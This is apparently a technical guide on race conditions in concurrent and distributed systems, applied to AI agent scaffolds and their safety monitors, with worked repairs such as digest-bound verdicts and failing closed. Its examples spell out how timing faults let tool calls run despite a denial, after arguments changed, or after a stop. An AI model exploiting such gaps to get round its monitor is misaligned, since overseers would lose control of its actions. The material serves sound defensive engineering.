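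Teams that rely on simulation also test the real system. *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator* (2026) describes a tool that can run the same algorithm in simulation or on real computers, because only real computers expose it to the operating system's scheduling, network sockets and failing machines. FoundationDB's developers test failures on real hardware. Brooker and colleagues inject faults into the deployed Aurora DSQL under load to confirm that it handles them as it did in simulation. For a scaffold, a few slow tests against the real monitor can serve the same purpose. The developer can use them to measure how long verdicts take and see what an outage looks like, then build that behavior into the stand-in.

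Simulation also doesn't guarantee that a rare ordering will occur. In *changed after approval*, suppose the scaffold writes a log message to disk between the check and the execution. If the simulated disk takes no time, the check and the execution happen at the same simulated moment, and the rewriting step can't come between them unless the simulator also shuffles events that share a time. If the disk takes 5 milliseconds and the rewriting step comes at a random moment within two seconds, the step has a 1 in 400 chance per run of falling between the check and the execution, and a developer needs about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Delaying the disk by a second in a quarter of the runs raises the chance per run to about 1 in 8.

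The developer could also let a scheduler such as PCT choose among the waiting events, which restores PCT's guarantee for faults of small depth. VK's developers wanted more certainty than random runs provide. They described their system in TLA+, used a model checker to list every state that the description can reach within chosen limits, and generated tests that together make every possible move from each of those states at least once. After each event, a test compares the real program's state with the description's. Kokorin and colleagues can run thousands of these tests per second on one core. However, developers have to write this second description of the system and keep it consistent with the code.

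## What have these methods found in production distributed systems?

PCT's guarantee and the limits on preemptions help only if real faults depend on the order of a few steps. Two collections of bugs from widely used software suggest that most do.

### How many steps a real bug needs

*Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs that developers had fixed in the MySQL database, the Apache web server, the Mozilla browser suite and the OpenOffice office suite. For 92% of the bugs, forcing a certain order on at most four memory accesses or lock operations makes the bug appear every time. For 96% of the bugs, the order involves no more than two threads, although MySQL and Apache can run hundreds.

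Of the 105 bugs, 31 were deadlocks. Of the other 74, 22 depended on the order of two accesses, 33 on three, 12 on four and seven on more. *Late denial* depends on the order of two steps and *changed after approval* on three, the two most common numbers among those 74 bugs.

These figures support testing tasks in pairs. Five tasks of ten steps each form only ten pairs. If the other three tasks run without interruption each time, there are about 1.8 million step orders to test across all ten pairs, compared with 4.8 × 10³¹ when all five tasks can interleave.

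Some of the bugs resemble those that occur in safety checks. In MySQL, one thread checked that a piece of text existed and then printed it, but another thread could delete the text between the check and the printing. In Mozilla, a program started a disk read and then set a flag to show that it was waiting. A callback cleared the flag when the read finished, but if the read finished very quickly, this happened before the program had set the flag, and the program waited forever. A scaffold that sends a call to its monitor before recording that the call is waiting could lose a fast verdict in the same way.

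Another MySQL bug was in a monitor thread that deliberately crashed the server if any other thread waited too long for a lock, on the assumption that the server had hung. With 2,048 worker threads, long waits were normal, so the monitor kept crashing a healthy server. Running a few steps in a particular order won't trigger this bug, because it depends on load.

In distributed systems, bugs can also depend on when messages arrive and when machines crash. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, Leesatapornwongsa presents TaxDC, a catalogue of 104 such bugs from four systems: the databases Cassandra and HBase, Hadoop MapReduce (which splits large computations among many machines) and ZooKeeper (which coordinates other distributed systems). A badly timed message triggers 64% of the bugs, a badly timed crash or reboot triggers 32%, and a combination of the two triggers the remaining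 4%. A single badly timed event is enough to trigger 92% of them.

For about 63% of the bugs, that event does damage only if the run also includes at least one fault, such as a crash, a timeout or a disk error. A test that reorders messages but never injects a fault can therefore find at most the other 37%. In 47% of the bugs, there is no explicit error at first. The system hangs, fails to send a message or silently stores wrong data, which is another reason to check a log of effects instead of waiting for an exception.

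One of the Hadoop bugs is *late denial* turned around. It involves a machine that runs tasks, a resource manager that tells it which tasks to start, and a job manager that can cancel them:

1. The resource manager sends a message to start a task.
2. The job manager decides that the task should not run, and sends a message to kill it.
3. The kill message arrives first. The machine has no such task yet, so it ignores the message.
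4. The start message arrives, and the machine starts the task.

Here the denial came too early. A scaffold that discards denials for calls it hasn't registered would have the same bug. A test that only delays the monitor would miss it, so the stand-in monitor should sometimes answer before the scaffold has registered the call.

In another Hadoop bug, a job has finished, so its manager sends a kill message to a backup copy of one task. But the backup has just finished too, and its completion message is already on the way. The manager receives a second completion message for the same task and throws an exception.

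Leesatapornwongsa suggests that developers fell into such traps because they trusted the rules of thumb that a direct message always arrives before one sent through a third machine, and that local work always finishes before a message can arrive. This is a guess about what the developers were thinking, but someone building a scaffold could easily make a similar assumption, such as that the local rule will always finish before the remote tool does.

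Both collections probably make bugs look simpler than they are. Lu and colleagues searched more than half a million reports for words like "race" and "deadlock", and kept only bugs with a clear explanation and a fix. TaxDC also leaves out bugs that developers never fixed or never described clearly. A bug that needs ten ordered steps is harder to explain and fix, so it is less likely to be included. One Cassandra bug that was included needs three separate pairs of messages to arrive in the wrong order, and took a full day to understand. A study of 200 concurrency bugs in the Linux kernel found that these bugs differ substantially from those in ordinary applications, so the percentages may not carry over to agent scaffolds.

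### A monitor in a telephone switch

The earliest of these cases is one of the closest to an agent's safety monitor. Godefroid, Hanmer and Jagadeesan (1998), in *Model Checking Without a Model*, applied VeriSoft to the "heart-beat monitor" in a Lucent telephone switch. The monitor regularly sends a message to another processor, which sends it back. If too many messages return late or not at all, the monitor stops routing new calls through that processor. Reacting too slowly leaves customers with unreliable calls, while reacting too readily blocks calls that would have gone through. Operators had to report long blockages to the US regulator.

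The program had been running for several years in more than a hundred switches. Some switches had stopped routing calls, and nobody could explain why. The original developers were no longer available, so a new team read the code and wrote a document describing how it worked. Godefroid and colleagues then tested whether the description was correct.

The testers needed only a few hours to get the first tests running, because VeriSoft runs the real code. They had to write a stand-in for the other processor, which used *VS_toss* to choose which messages to lose or delay. One search covered more than three million states in about eight hours and confirmed the shortest time in which the monitor could block calls.

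Of the seven properties they examined, three turned out to be false. One of these was "the monitor always leaves its second stage after a fixed time". The monitor has three stages and can block calls only in the third. It also keeps a count that rises with late messages and falls with punctual ones. VeriSoft found this sequence within minutes:

1. The first two messages are slightly late. The count reaches 2, and the monitor enters the second stage.
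2. The next two messages are on time, and the count drops to 0.
3. From then on, every other message is late, so the count moves back and forth between 0 and 1.
4. The code considers leaving the second stage only when the count reaches 2, which no longer happens.

After a hundred more rounds, the monitor was still in the second stage. Half of all messages were late, and the monitor could do nothing about the delays.

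The second property that proved false was that the monitor's behaviour doesn't depend on when the switch was started. The monitor stored messages in a small array. If several had arrived since its last check, it handled them by their position in the array rather than in the order it had sent them. When one message was late and another was on time, the order in which the monitor handled them determined whether it moved to the next stage. Their positions depended on how long the switch had been running, so even if two switches had the same delays, it could happen that only one of them blocked calls. A scaffold that collects verdicts in a list and processes them by position has the same weakness when one verdict is an approval and another withdraws that approval.

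The third was a mistake in the document, not the software: the document said that a late message added one to the count, when it could add two. No evidence links these behaviours to the unexplained blockages that had prompted the work. Even so, the developers agreed to put the corrections into the next release, though they had been very reluctant to change code that affected millions of calls a day.

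### Cancelled work that ran anyway

Ten years later, testers at Microsoft were using a tool called CHESS every day. It tries orders with few preemptions first. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs*, by Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, reports that CHESS found 27 bugs in eight Microsoft systems. A Heisenbug is a bug that tends to disappear when somebody tries to study it. Most of the systems were libraries for running work in parallel, but they also included the data-processing system Dryad and the research operating system Singularity.

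One of the bugs resembles an agent that carries on after a stop order. It was in a library whose workers take tasks from shared queues. A nightly test that had passed for months suddenly hung. CHESS found the cause after 6,737 interleavings, in just over twenty seconds:

1. Worker A registers to process a set of tasks, and the scheduler pauses it before it receives them.
2. Worker B starts to cancel all the tasks. The scheduler pauses B after the first one.
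3. The code should have marked the queue as "cancellation in progress", but it doesn't.
4. Worker A resumes, sees nothing wrong and processes the tasks that B is cancelling.
5. This raises an exception, which leads to a deadlock.

The same thing can happen when a user presses stop while an agent has several tool calls waiting. If the scaffold cancels the calls one at a time without first setting a stop flag, a worker can start one of the remaining calls after the user has pressed stop.

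One person took less than an hour to set up CHESS for this test, separate the failing test from the rest and reproduce the bug. Singularity needed changes to about 300 lines in four files. For the other systems, the testers mostly removed things from existing stress tests. They reduced the number of threads, since CHESS doesn't need many to produce unusual orderings, and took out the random pauses that earlier testers had added to vary the timing.

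Of the 27 bugs, 25 were new to the developers, and 21 of those had never shown up in many months of stress testing. The other four had caused occasional failures that nobody could explain. CHESS also reproduced every stress-test failure that users had reported to its developers. It reproduced the four unexplained failures with fewer than ten threads and two preemptions. This is consistent with the bug studies but proves little about faults that need more preemptions.

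### Replies that came too late

CHESS controls the threads inside one program. In 2009, Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *MODIST*, did the same for whole distributed systems without changing their code. Their tool sits between each program and Windows. It decides which message arrives next, when a timer runs out and which machine crashes. They tested three systems that keep copies of data on several machines:

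| System | Lines of code | Bugs | Of which in the protocol itself | Bugs per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley DB, an open-source database | 172,100 | 7 | 2 | 0.04 |
| MPS, a Microsoft library for keeping copies identical | 53,500 | 13 | 2 | 0.24 |
| PacificA, a storage system | 12,000 | 15 | 6 | 1.25 |

MODIST found a case where MPS acted on a reply too late, even though MPS had been managing data centres with more than 100,000 machines for over two years. In MPS, one copy acts as the primary and holds a lease, a permission that runs out unless the primary renews it. A copy that has missed some updates enters a learning state and asks the others for them. When it has caught up, it checks the lease and, if the lease has run out, tries to become the primary itself.

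1. Copy A notices that it has missed some updates, and asks B and C for them.
2. B replies. Two copies out of three are enough, so A leaves the learning state and goes back to normal work.
3. C is the primary, but its reply is delayed. Meanwhile, its lease runs out as far as A can tell.
4. C's reply finally arrives, and A handles it as if it were still learning.
5. When A has finished, it sees that the lease has run out and tries to become the primary. The designers had ruled out this move from normal work, so an assertion fails, and A crashes and restarts.

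A had stopped waiting for the reply at step 2, but the code that handled replies never checked whether A was still waiting. A scaffold that stops waiting for a verdict, moves on and then processes the verdict when it arrives would have the same bug. The damage in MPS was small because it restarts a copy whenever an assertion fails while the others keep running, but an agent's tool call usually has no second copy to fall back on.

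Berkeley DB had a similar problem. One copy of the database became the primary and then had to step down. It crashed when it received a request that had been sent to it while it was still the primary.

The table shows how much a bug count depends on who does the testing. Testing found about thirty times as many bugs per line in PacificA as in Berkeley DB, but Yang and colleagues had built PacificA themselves. They could fix each bug quickly and look for the next, and they knew the system well enough to write more assertions. Of the 35 bugs, 25 appeared when the tests made operating system calls fail. Only ten were protocol bugs, which needed an unusual order of messages and crashes. These made machines crash or left the system unable to make progress. None of the 35 made the copies disagree or broke any other safety property that the tests checked.

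MODIST also compared systematic and random search on MPS. With two machines and at most two messages each, systematic search using dynamic partial-order reduction covered all 115,425 classes of orders in 134,627 runs, while random search covered only 5.7% of them in 200,000 runs. But with three machines and no limit on messages, systematic search reached fewer than 30 different states of the protocol in 50,000 runs, because it kept varying the last few steps of one long run. Random search reached far more. The best method combined the two by starting from a random run, searching systematically around it for a while, and then starting again from another random run.

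This suggests searching exhaustively when a scaffold test has one call and one monitor, and using some randomness when it covers a whole task.

Crashes make the search much larger, since a crash can come between any two messages. *SAMC* (Leesatapornwongsa et al., 2014) reduced the search by giving the checker information about what the program does with each message. Suppose messages a and b are on their way to one machine, and c and d to another. They can arrive in 24 orders. A checker that has only each message's destination can ignore the order between machines, which leaves four cases, because a can come before or after b, and c before or after d. If the checker also has the information that the first machine will discard b in its current state, it can ignore the order of a and b too, which leaves two cases.

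This kind of knowledge made SAMC ten to a hundred times as fast as earlier checkers at finding bugs that need several crashes and restarts. But someone who knows the program has to write the rules, and a wrong rule can make the checker miss a bug. A scaffold developer could write similar rules, for example that a second denial of the same call changes nothing.

Ten years after SAMC checked ZooKeeper, *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reported six severe bugs in it, which broke five kinds of rule. Its method checks a specification of the system instead of the code. The specification is detailed for the parts that developers have just changed and coarse for the rest, which keeps the search small enough to finish. ZooKeeper's developers have accepted the fixes. A system can still have bugs after one round of model checking, partly because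 its developers keep changing it.

### A dead server that came back on paper

In *Uncovering Bugs in Distributed Storage Systems during Testing (not in Production!)* (2016), Deligiannis, McCutchen and colleagues applied these methods to three storage systems in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They used P#, an extension of C# for writing programs as state machines that send each other messages. The test tool controls the order of the messages and can add failures. The team found many bugs, which the developers confirmed and fixed.

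One of these bugs was in the program that keeps enough copies of each block of data. It maintains two tables. One lists which servers hold each block, and the other records when each server last sent a heartbeat, a regular sign of life. A repair loop looks for blocks with too few copies and has new ones made. The failure went like this:

1. A server fails and its heartbeats stop. The manager removes it from both tables.
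2. A report that the server sent before it failed, listing the blocks it holds, arrives late.
3. The manager trusts the report and lists the dead server as a holder of those blocks again. It doesn't put the server back in the heartbeat table.
4. The repair loop counts the dead server's copies and concludes that nothing is missing.
5. The manager removes only servers whose heartbeats have expired, and this one is no longer in the heartbeat table. The wrong entry stays for good, and the blocks remain one copy short.

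Qadeer and Huang (2016) describe a one-line repair in *Uncovering Distributed Storage System Bugs in Testing (not in Production!)*. When a report arrives, the manager now also updates the heartbeat table, so a dead server expires a second time. After the repair, they ran the test 100,000 times in less than an hour without a failure.

Agent software could have the same fault. Suppose a scaffold stops waiting for a monitor's verdict on a call after 30 seconds and deletes its record of the call. If an approval then arrives and the code creates a new record for it, no timer will remove that approval. A later retry of the call could run on that approval long after the situation the monitor judged has changed.

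Microsoft's Azure Batch team rewrote one of its main components in P#. The engineers said that systematic testing covered much more than days of stress testing had, and that it found hundreds of bugs, many of them before the code was checked in. That count isn't comparable with the 27 bugs from CHESS, because testing new code finds many bugs that any later test would also have caught, whereas CHESS was used on code that had already been through months of testing.

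Few teams will rewrite a working program just to use a test tool. With Coyote, Microsoft's successor to P#, they mostly don't have to. It works on ordinary asynchronous C# programs and takes control of their tasks by modifying the compiled code before the test. Most scaffolds are also ordinary asynchronous programs, although usually in Python or TypeScript, so Coyote is a better model for a scaffold tester than P#.

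### Exhaustive and random checks side by side

Amazon used both kinds of search on ShardStore, a program of more than 40,000 lines of Rust that stores data on the disks of its S3 storage service. For small, critical pieces such as hand-written locks, the engineers used Loom, an open-source checker that tries every interleaving. Larger tests have too many interleavings for that, so Amazon wrote Shuttle, which chooses interleavings at random and can use PCT. The two tools accept similar tests, and developers can choose between them based on the size of the code.

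One race that Shuttle found was between two background jobs. The first tidies up the index that says where data is stored, and the second frees disk space that nothing uses any more:

1. The tidying job writes a new piece of the index to disk.
2. Before it has recorded where the piece is, the other job scans that part of the disk. It finds a piece that nothing refers to, and discards it.
3. The tidying job records the location of the discarded piece, and recent index entries are lost.

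This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. When the second job checked, nothing referred to that part of the disk, but the first job was about to record the location. The engineers fixed the fault by stopping the second job from touching that part of the disk until the first had done so.

In 2021 Amazon's engineers reported that their checks on ShardStore had kept 16 problems out of production. That total covers more than races, because the engineers also simulated crashes at awkward moments and compared ShardStore with a very simple program that should give the same answers. It therefore reflects the whole set of checks more than what Loom or Shuttle would find alone.

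### What TigerBeetle's simulator missed

In all of these examples, the tools found bugs. TigerBeetle, a financial database designed from the start to run in simulation, shows what such a tool can miss. In 2025 Jepsen tested it from the outside. Jepsen starts a real cluster, sends it requests, causes network and disk faults, and checks whether the responses are consistent with one another.

TigerBeetle, whose developers simulate disk faults extensively, handled damaged disks extremely well. But Jepsen found that queries with several conditions could omit matching records. Servers could crash during an upgrade, and a client library could crash when a program closed it. A single failed machine could make requests much slower until it recovered. Clients also retried failed requests forever, so the calling program was never notified of the failure.

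The missing query results are the most instructive, because TigerBeetle's own random tests could reach this code but had not generated the combination of stored data and query that exposed the fault. A better scheduler wouldn't have helped, since the test needed different inputs rather than a different order. Similarly, if the stand-in model in a scaffold test always requests one tool call at a time, even a million seeds won't test two calls in the same reply.

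The simulation could not detect the other problems. A client library runs inside the customer's program, which is not part of the simulated cluster. A slow answer does not violate any rule about correct data, so an oracle that checks only the data will not flag it.

TigerBeetle's developers have since fixed nearly everything on the list. They kept the endless retries, which are deliberate. A scaffold that endlessly retried its requests to a monitor would satisfy the safety property but violate eventual progress.

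### What would ordinary testing have found?

It is hard to say how much of this success is due to the tools. A team that spends months on a model checker and finds nothing has little to publish, so most failures go unreported. The people who report results have usually built the tool themselves. CHESS is a partial exception, because Microsoft testers who had not built it found more than half of the bugs credited to it. Jepsen is another, though it was used to test a database, not to promote a scheduler.

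The counts also use different units, so they can't be meaningfully added up or used to rank the tools. Musuvathi and colleagues count mistakes in the code, so a bug that caused more than 30 seemingly unrelated test failures counts once. The telephone study counts false beliefs about a program, MODIST's total includes crashes after a failed system call, and ShardStore's includes faults that don't involve concurrency.

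What most of the studies lack is a comparison with the testing that developers would have done anyway:

| Tool | Reported finds | Comparison with other testing |
|---|---|---|
| VeriSoft | 3 of 7 assumed properties false | The program had run for years in over 100 switches |
| CHESS | 27 bugs | 21 had not appeared in months of stress tests |
| MODIST | 35 bugs | One of the three systems had over two years in production |
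| SAMC | Deep bugs, 10 to 100 times as fast | Measured against other checkers only |
| P# in Azure Batch | Hundreds of bugs | The engineers' own impression |
| Loom, Shuttle and other checks on ShardStore | 16 problems | None |

A bug's years in production show only that nobody had traced a failure to it. Users may have hit it and restarted the machine. The figure for CHESS is the best evidence in the table, but CHESS and the stress tests didn't run the same tests or get the same amount of computer time. The comparison that gave Fray and two other tools ten minutes each per program was fairer, but it only compared specialized tools with each other.

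*Simple testing can prevent most critical failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 failures that users had reported in large distributed systems, and found that simple tests of error-handling code could have prevented most of the catastrophic ones. The 25 MODIST bugs that came from failed system calls are of this kind. Before installing a scheduler, developers should test how their software behaves when the monitor crashes, hangs or returns nonsense.

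The schedulers are still needed, because the late report in Azure and the late reply in MPS both required a particular order of events, and a test that only made one call fail would have passed. When a controlled scheduler finds a failure, a team can easily check whether the scheduler was needed to find it by running the same test, with the same oracle, on the ordinary event loop for the same length of time. If the test fails there too, the team was missing a test. If it passes every time, the scheduler found something that the team's other tests would probably have missed.

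## How are such races repaired, and what do the repairs cost?

To prevent a bad effect, a scaffold has to wait for the verdict, make sure that the verdict still applies when the tool starts, and treat a missing verdict as a denial. Cancelling a running tool or undoing its work only limits the damage. The table applies each repair on its own to the two running examples:

| Repair | Orders of *late denial* that fail | Orders of *changed after approval* that fail |
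|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 6 | 1 of 22 |
| Wait for the verdict | 0 of 1 | 1 of 22 |
| Tie the verdict to the call, then check and start in one step | 0 of 1 | 0 of 21 |
| Treat timeouts and errors as denials | No change unless the scaffold also waits | 1 of 22 |
| Cancel the agent's task after a denial | 3 of 6 | 1 of 22 |
| Undo the effect after a denial | 5 of 6, though some effects can be undone | 1 of 22, and no denial prompts anyone to undo it |

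### Waiting for the verdict

Waiting for the verdict leaves M1 M2 A1 A2 as the only possible order of *late denial*. A test can check this by holding back the stand-in monitor's verdict and running everything else until nothing is ready. The log should show no effects. The test then delivers a denial, runs the loop again and confirms that the log is still empty. A second run with an approval should produce exactly one effect.

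The delay depends on the monitor. In the intercept-evaluate-commit cycle of Solko-Breslin and colleagues, the monitor calculates an upper limit on the probability that a call would break a policy, for example by sending out a file that may contain personal data. This took an average of 221 milliseconds for recorded shell tasks and 303 for recorded tool-using agents. The tests left out histories with more than 12 input facts and rules, so these averages apply only to short histories. On a set of programs with more tangled dependencies, the average was 1.9 seconds.

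A rival method took an average of 7.2 seconds per call for the tool-using agents, which would add six minutes to a task with 50 calls. On several tasks it reached the 15-second limit and used looser estimates instead, which made it block some safe actions.

Developers can reduce the delay by running simple rules first and sending a slow monitor only the calls those rules can't decide. But waiting doesn't prevent *changed after approval* races, and it gives other tasks more time to change the arguments.

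### Tying the verdict to the call

The scaffold also needs to confirm that the call it is about to run is the one the monitor judged. It can do this by comparing digests (hashes of each call's text), since different texts practically never have the same digest.

```python
def pack(call):
    return json.dumps([call.id, call.tool, call.arguments], sort_keys=True)

def digest(text):
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

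async def run_checked(call):
    verdict = await ask_monitor(pack(call))

    # No scheduling point from here until the tool starts.
    packed = pack(call)
    if verdict.decision != "allow" or verdict.digest != digest(packed):
        return refuse(call)
    _, tool, arguments = json.loads(packed)      # a private copy
    return await tools[tool](**arguments)
```

*ask_monitor* returns the monitor's decision and the digest of the text it judged. If another task changes the arguments in the meantime, the digests differ and the scaffold rejects the call. A change after the second *pack* doesn't affect the tool, which uses its own copy.

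In *changed after approval*, this repair merges steps 20 and 21. The agent's task now has 20 steps, so the rewriting step can fall in 21 places. In 20 of them, it comes before the merged step, and the scaffold refuses the call. In the last, it comes after it, when the tool has already started with the approved arguments.

The text also includes the call's identifier, so a late approval of call 17 can't release call 18, even if their arguments are the same. If the monitor can withdraw approvals, the merged step must also check for a withdrawal, because one could arrive after the verdict but before the task resumes. A scaffold that stores approvals should delete each one upon use, or a retry could repeat the action under the same approval.

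This repair makes some harmless calls fail. If a guardrail strips a password from a request after the monitor has checked it, the request will now be refused. The scaffold should therefore finish all rewriting before it sends a call to the monitor, or submit the changed call for a new check.

A digest of the arguments also can't show whether anything outside them has changed, such as whether order 123 has shipped since the manager approved its cancellation. To catch this, the verdict must include the version number of each record the monitor relied on, and the tool must make its change only if those versions are still current. The test changes the record after the approval and before the tool starts.

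Limits that cover several calls, such as a $100 budget with two simultaneous $60 payments, need a further step. The scaffold can lock the budget while it checks and makes one payment, so the other has to wait. If the monitor takes 0.6 seconds per payment, checking ten simultaneous payments would take at least six seconds. Alternatively, the scaffold can check payments in parallel and, just before releasing each one, verify that no other payment has gone through since the monitor ran. If one has, the scaffold runs the monitor again. Database programmers call these approaches pessimistic locking and optimistic concurrency control.

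### Agents that share state

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) applies the optimistic approach to documents that several agents read and write. Its server logs which version of each document an agent has fetched. When the agent saves its work, the server takes a lock, compares the logged versions with the current ones and writes only if they all match. Otherwise the agent must reread the documents and redo its work. In one example, an agent switches a project's database schema from PostgreSQL to SQLite while two others are writing code for the old schema. The server rejects their work until they have read the new one.

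Khan used a proof checker to prove that the algorithm never accepts a save if another document in the agent's log has changed since the agent fetched it. The proof holds for any number of agents, but it relies on one unproved axiom and covers the abstract algorithm, not the Rust code. In tests of the code, where agents competed for the same documents, S-Bus and two equivalents built on PostgreSQL and Redis refused 427,308 saves between them and accepted none based on an outdated fetch. A team that already uses one of those databases can therefore get the same protection from it. Unlike the other two systems, S-Bus doesn't require agents to declare what they have read.

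Retries can add a lot of time. With four agents writing to one document, the check raised the median run time from 38 to 131 seconds. All 40 of the agents' contributions survived, compared with 10 without the check, but this isn't always an advantage. In another test with a single shared document, S-Bus preserved all the agents' conflicting edits, and a language-model judge found contradictions in every final version produced with the check, compared with 86% of those produced without it.

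An agent may also run out of retries. With 16 agents writing to one document, the server refused 85.6% of attempts. If refusals are independent, an agent has a 54% chance of succeeding within the default five attempts and would need 20 attempts for a 95% chance. A test of whether agents eventually make progress should therefore have several of them compete for the same record.

S-Bus can't observe what a model remembers. In one multi-agent test, agents fetched only 26.1% of the documents they referred to in the same step as the reference. The server's log of earlier fetches covers many of the rest, but it doesn't show which documents influenced the model. A safety monitor that relies on the conversation has the same limitation.

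A month later, Khan (2026) precisely defined several such faults in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*. In the most basic, stale generation, an agent reads a value, and another agent changes it while the first agent's model is still writing its reply. The first agent then saves work based on the old value. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault in which a model call runs between the check and the use.

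Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, to prove that the fault detectors match their definitions exactly. Khan also proved that three ways of running agents prevent stale generation, although one of them does so only if every agent writes something. That one doesn't check agents that only read, and 3% of sessions in one test still had the fault. This matters for safety checks because a monitor often reads, writes nothing to the shared store and passes on a conclusion. The proofs assume that the program's locks work and that no operation is interrupted.

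In these tests, optimistic checking added about 8% to token use in one workload and no clearly measurable amount in the others. Pessimistic locking raised the cost of the worst workload by 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under heavy competition, each refusal by the optimistic check led to roughly one extra model reply. For example, when 9% of attempts failed, token use rose by about 10%.

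Stale information does the most damage to agents that make judgements. Khan took cases in which an agent had read a document while it was still empty, and asked the model again with the document filled in. The reviewer agent changed its judgement in all 43 cases, while an editor agent that wrote its own text did so in none of 100.

Khan could not establish how often these faults happen in deployed systems. Of the 1,242 agent records in a public collection, 600 could be converted for the detector, and none of those contained stale generation. However, few of the 600 had two agents reading and writing the same data, which the fault requires. Khan reproduced a lost update in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, using the project's own regression test.

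Khan also found a different kind of fault in LangGraph. When a model requests several tools in one reply, LangGraph's standard component for running them starts them all together, so their effects occur in the order they finish. In the test, a model requested five steps that began with creating a database and ended with sending live traffic to it. If the last tool was the fastest, the traffic started before the database existed. The component always listed the results in the requested order, so the conversation looked correct. With GPT-4o-mini, the effects occurred in the wrong order in 22 of 30 trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never requested more than one tool at a time. Running the tools one after another removed the fault but lost the parallelism. The framework and the model's requests were real, but Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays.

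### Treating a missing verdict as a denial

Failing open after a timeout would bring *late denial* back. To fail closed, the code above needs a few more lines around the request:

```python
    try:
        async with asyncio.timeout(30):
            verdict = await ask_monitor(pack(call))
    except Exception:
        return refuse(call, reason="no verdict")
```

In current versions of Python, *except Exception* doesn't catch a task's cancellation, so the user can still stop the agent while it waits. The test should make the monitor crash, hang and return nonsense. It should also deliver an approval after the timeout and confirm that the tool still doesn't run.

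A runtime can fail closed on errors and still allow calls by default. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an agent runtime that denies malformed calls and unknown tools. But in its published decision procedure, a call to a known tool still runs if no rule matches it, unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation.

The main objection to failing closed is that a broken monitor can stop all work. *Agent Shell hard-locks* (jsolly, July 2026) reports a case in Cursor. jsolly had a hook that checked shell commands and was set to fail closed. Cursor sometimes failed to start the hook, treated the failure as a denial and blocked the agent's shell. The hook's script worked and normally finished in about a second. Reloading the window fixed the problem, and sometimes it went away by itself after a few minutes. One log contained 163 of these errors.

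The outage was itself partly a race. Some hooks ran before the component that starts them was ready. Others failed after the user had moved an agent into an empty window. Cursor's staff later fixed both causes, but Cursor still treats a hook it can't start as a denial. jsolly had already decided to keep the setting, because "the guard is the point", when Cursor's staff advised doing so.

The same report also supports failing closed. Every type of hook was failing, including the general one that runs before each tool. By default, Cursor lets an action go ahead when its hook fails, so a user without the strict setting could have worked unprotected without noticing. jsolly found the fault because it blocked the shell.

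Several measures make outages less disruptive. If 1% of monitor calls time out independently, one retry per call reduces the share of 50-call tasks with at least one refusal from 39.5% to 0.5%. Retries don't help in a long outage, but the scaffold can still run harmless tools, save the pending calls and alert a person. It should also tell the model that the monitor gave no verdict, so that the model doesn't treat the outage as a decision about its plan.

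Asking a person to approve every call during an outage is a weaker fallback. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that it can cause approval fatigue, where people get so many requests that they stop reading them carefully.

### Cancelling a running tool

Some decisions to stop come after the tool has started, for example when a user presses stop or a monitor withdraws its approval. The scaffold then has to pass the cancellation on to the tool. Agentao sends a signal to each tool that supports cancellation, but other tools keep running. It also logs an outcome for every call that has started. Jin and colleagues illustrated the design with three case studies but did not measure its speed or reliability.

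Cancellation can't replace waiting. If the monitor in *late denial* cancels the agent's task at M2, this helps only in the two orders where M2 comes between A1 and A2. In the other three failing orders, the tool has already run by M2.

Nor can cancellation undo an effect, because it only stops steps that have not happened yet. Consider a tool that sends an email through a remote server:

| When the cancellation arrives | What happens |
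|---|---|
| Before the request leaves | The tool sends nothing |
| After the request leaves, but before the server replies | The server may send the email anyway |
| After the server replies | The email has gone |

In the middle case, the scaffold should log the outcome as unknown and query the server for the result. If the scaffold logs the call as cancelled, the agent may send the email again. To test this, the developer cancels the tool at each of its scheduling points in turn and keeps the event loop running. The stand-in server should keep its own log of effects, since a log inside the cancelled task would not record an email that the server sends later.

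### Holding effects back, or undoing them

Many actions can first be staged in a form that is easy to discard, such as a draft email, a message in an outbox, or edits on a separate branch. The agent keeps working while the monitor checks the staged result, and the scaffold waits for the monitor's decision only before sending or merging. This prevents the race in both examples if that last step uses the digest check. The test denies the call after the agent has staged it, then confirms that nothing has left the outbox, even after a restart.

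In one of Jin and colleagues' case studies, a support agent may draft replies freely, but the scaffold sends a reply automatically only if the agent's confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that number itself as an argument to the call, so this check shouldn't be the only one.

If an effect has already happened, the scaffold can sometimes compensate for it with a second action, such as refunding a payment or restoring a file from a backup. The result is rarely the same as if nothing had happened, because a customer may have seen the charge, or another program may have tried to read the file while it was missing. The test should stop the scaffold between the effect and its compensation, restart it, and check that the compensation still happens.

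Other agents may also have built on the result. Khan tested a rule that discards all work based on a step that is later retracted. In 600 sessions with three models, a supervising agent retracted 120 plans. Without the rule, work based on the retracted plan always remained, and with the rule, none did. But only 80% of the sessions kept the second agent's work, because the rule discarded it in the others. The rule also has to act before that work has outside effects, since discarding the work doesn't recall an email the second agent has already sent to a customer.

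Compensation has another problem with *changed after approval*. The monitor approved the call, so the scaffold receives no denial to indicate that something went wrong. A developer could run the *violations* function on the production log and start compensation when it finds a violation.

### When a check can run in parallel

An agent doesn't need to wait before every call if a wrong call can do no lasting harm. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes deciding when to check a rule based on what kind of rule it is. The scaffold enforces hard limits before or during the action, and can check softer ones afterwards. If a person has to decide, the time they have to answer depends on how long the action can still be reversed. In a simulated purchasing task, this arrangement allowed no violations of hard limits when the checks made no mistakes. It also reduced overruns of a softer limit by 89.5% compared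 with policy rules alone. Besanson attributes that reduction to how the system responds after an action. The simulation doesn't predict results in real purchasing.

For a reversible action, a parallel check is reasonable if the slowest possible verdict still leaves enough time to undo the action, and nobody relies on the result in the meantime. An outbox that holds messages for 30 seconds leaves enough time for a monitor that answers within two seconds, but not for a person who may take an hour.

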